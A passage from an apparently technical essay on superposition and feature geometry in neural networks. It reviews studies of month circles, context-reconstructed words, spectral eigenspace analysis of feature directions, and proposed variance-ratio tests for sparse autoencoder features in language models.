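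In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months lay around a circle, and a linear decoder recovered them with an R² of 0.98. "Christmas" pointed in a similar direction to "December", so "December" raised the estimate for "Christmas" when both words were present. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, its estimate was 0.2 instead of 1. Relying on context therefore weakens the estimate when a text mentions Christmas in an unusual setting.

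"Beatles" is a more extreme case, with an R² above 0.5 on ordinary text but close to zero when the word appeared alone. In 81% of the samples that contained it, the other words improved its estimate. When those words appeared without it, the ReLU and a negative bias mostly prevented a false positive. The network therefore reconstructs "Beatles" largely from words such as the band members' surnames, and its activation contains little information about whether the word itself appeared. Words with an R² below 0.3 also formed clusters, so a word's sensible position in the map doesn't show that a network has kept the information about that word.

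Prieto and colleagues used an R² threshold of 0.5 and found 522 words in linear superposition and 4,073 in non-linear superposition in a network with 800 dimensions. If the test covered the whole vocabulary, the network did not recover the remaining 5,405 words to that standard. The packing degree is 0.65 for linear decoding and 5.7 with the non-linear words included, so this network needs the ReLU to represent more words than it has dimensions. Correlations can help it do so, as they do for "Beatles".

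The 522 words were also the most frequent, and a network without a ReLU would favour frequent words even if they occurred independently. A useful control would be to shuffle each word separately across samples and retrain the network, since shuffling keeps each word's frequency but removes its correlations with other words.

Larger text blocks also produced more low-rank structure. Fewer principal directions covered 95% of the variance, and a linear decoder could reproduce more of the network's output. The choice of 20-line blocks therefore affects how important linear superposition appears, and nobody knows which block size best matches the features active at one token of a language model.

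### Shapes that do not come from co-occurrence

Some networks arrange features in circles even though the features occur together no more often than chance. Prieto and colleagues explain this by distinguishing presence-coding from value-coding features. A presence-coding feature is a yes-or-no property that a linear classifier can detect, such as whether the token is "cat". A value-coding feature is a number that a weighted sum of the coordinates gives, such as a latitude or the cosine of an angle.

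They trained one network to add numbers modulo 113 and another to predict the compass direction between pairs of US cities. Each pair appeared only once, so the inputs had no correlations. The first network still learned circles. The second learned a map, from which a linear probe predicted the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the directions that encoded the circles or the map left accuracy at 94.0% for addition and 93.2% for cities, compared with 100% and 97.9% for the full networks. Removing those directions reduced accuracy to 3.1% and 22.4%.

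Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a shape matches the pattern of co-occurrence. This works for their artificial tasks, but a language model's circle of months could pass the check whether it comes from co-occurrence or from computation. Nearby months occur together more often in text, and the models that can count forward from a given month use the circle to do so.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating the causes with an experiment on word embeddings. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, they removed every sentence in which two months occurred together. The months still formed a circle when the embeddings had a moderate number of dimensions. The use of many other words varies with the time of year, and their co-occurrence with each month was enough to preserve the order. The circle therefore doesn't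 depend on direct correlations between the months, but it can still come from their co-occurrence with other words.

Karkada and colleagues also derived the shape. If how often two words occur together depends only on the distance between them around a cycle, the principal components of their vectors are sine and cosine waves. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, the variance of the nth pair of waves is proportional to

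1 / (1 + π²σ²n²)

where a larger σ means a slower decline. For large σ this is close to 1/n², which gives a participation ratio of 5 however many words lie on the cycle. The predicted curves closely matched both word embeddings and the internal activations of a language model. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and uses it to explain why language models arrange celestial objects on a sphere.

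### Finding features that share a subspace

Comparing feature directions two at a time doesn't show how they are organised as a whole. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, instead analyse the matrix

F = w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ + … + wₙwₙᵀ

The eigenspaces of F are perpendicular subspaces. F stretches every vector in a given eigenspace by the same factor, the eigenvalue. If P projects onto one eigenspace, then |Pwᵢ|² / |wᵢ|² is the share of feature i that lies in it. Two features that lie entirely in different eigenspaces are perpendicular, so they can't interfere.

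In one example, rock, paper and scissors are 120° apart in a plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to it. F has eigenvalue 1.5 in the plane and 2 along the line. Each feature lies in one eigenspace, so the eigenspaces still separate the two games after shuffling the order of the five directions or rotating the space.

To find out when features separate this cleanly, Ivanov and colleagues use a measure of how much of a dimension each feature occupies:

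Dᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)², summing over all j, including i

A feature perpendicular to all the others has Dᵢ = 1, while each feature in an opposite pair has Dᵢ = 0.5. The sum of the Dᵢ can't exceed the rank of W, and the paper proves that it equals the rank exactly when each feature lies within a single eigenspace. The features that share an eigenspace then form a tight frame, like the triangles and pentagons in the original toy model.

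Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 equally important features, 16 to 512 dimensions, and sparsity from 0 to 99%. The sum of Dᵢ was always close to the number of dimensions, but it fell slightly short when features were very sparse, and some features then spread over several eigenspaces. The researchers have confirmed only in toy models that networks use nearly their full capacity, and they have not directly measured whether each feature of a language model lies in a single eigenspace.

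They also distinguish incidental interference, where unrelated features share dimensions to save space, from structural interference, where features share dimensions because they are related. But F depends only on the features' directions, so an opposite pair looks the same whether it represents heads and tails or two unrelated rare words. Two triangles in perpendicular planes also have the same eigenvalue, so they would appear as one group. Eigenspaces can show which features share a subspace, but explaining why requires data on when the features are active.

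### From known features to language models

Prieto and colleagues' closest model to a language model is a two-layer transformer that predicts which words have appeared in the text so far. It developed semantic clusters and arranged the months in a circle. However, it doesn't predict the next token, and its task is essentially the same as the autoencoder's.

Evidence from actual language models is limited. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models align related features rather than keeping them nearly perpendicular, but the result is based on a fairly small set of human-rated features. Michaud and colleagues found that SAE directions tend to have much closer neighbours than random directions, although few pairs were almost parallel. Both results fit the idea that models place correlated features in similar directions, but the directions could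 also be similar because the features have similar meanings or because the SAE split one feature into several.

Interference in language models isn't always helpful. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) reports that interference between the features of two concepts predicts when a model will fail to combine them. This is compatible with the bag-of-words results, because directions that suit common combinations can cause errors on unusual ones.

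Co-occurrence also leaves much of the unevenness in language models unexplained. It doesn't explain why rogue dimensions lie in individual coordinates, since rotating all the directions together would work equally well, or why massive activations occur, since they hardly depend on the text.

### Separating correlation from frequency

Low participation ratios could come from correlated features with similar directions, or simply from a few features that vary much more than the rest. The total variance of the activations can help distinguish these explanations. If an SAE's directions dᵢ have length 1 and vᵢ is the variance of the strength zᵢ, the total variance of its reconstructions is

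Σ vᵢ + Σ Cov(zᵢ, zⱼ) (dᵢ · dⱼ), the second sum over i ≠ j

Dividing this by Σ vᵢ gives a ratio that is 1 for independent features, no matter how unequal their frequencies are. The ratio also stays near 1 if features are correlated but their directions are random, because the dot products are negative as often as they are positive. It rises above 1 if features that occur together point in similar directions. In the cricket and baseball example, the ratio is 1.5 after allowing for the shorter directions, whatever the frequencies of the two games.

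A second measurement would be to shuffle each feature's strengths across tokens, rebuild the activations and recalculate the participation ratio, which would show how much correlations affect it. Shuffling preserves each feature's direction and frequency, so if the ratio stays low, unequal variances or crowded directions are enough to explain it. If it rises substantially, correlations are part of the cause. Neither Prieto and colleagues nor Ivanov and colleagues make these comparisons in a language model.

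The main difficulty is finding the features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) shows that its SAE training method recovers features only if they don't occur together too often, so SAEs may fail on the correlated features this explanation depends on. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) notes that SAE entries can be active together because they represent parts of the same curve, rather than because separate concepts occur together. Such entries would raise the variance ratio, so researchers would need to group them first. Entries that represent the same feature on different inputs would lower the ratio.

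*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) adds that when an SAE has separate reading and writing directions, similar writing directions don't necessarily mean that the features interfere. The bag-of-words networks would be a good first test of the variance ratio, because researchers can compare the features an SAE learns from them with the true ones.
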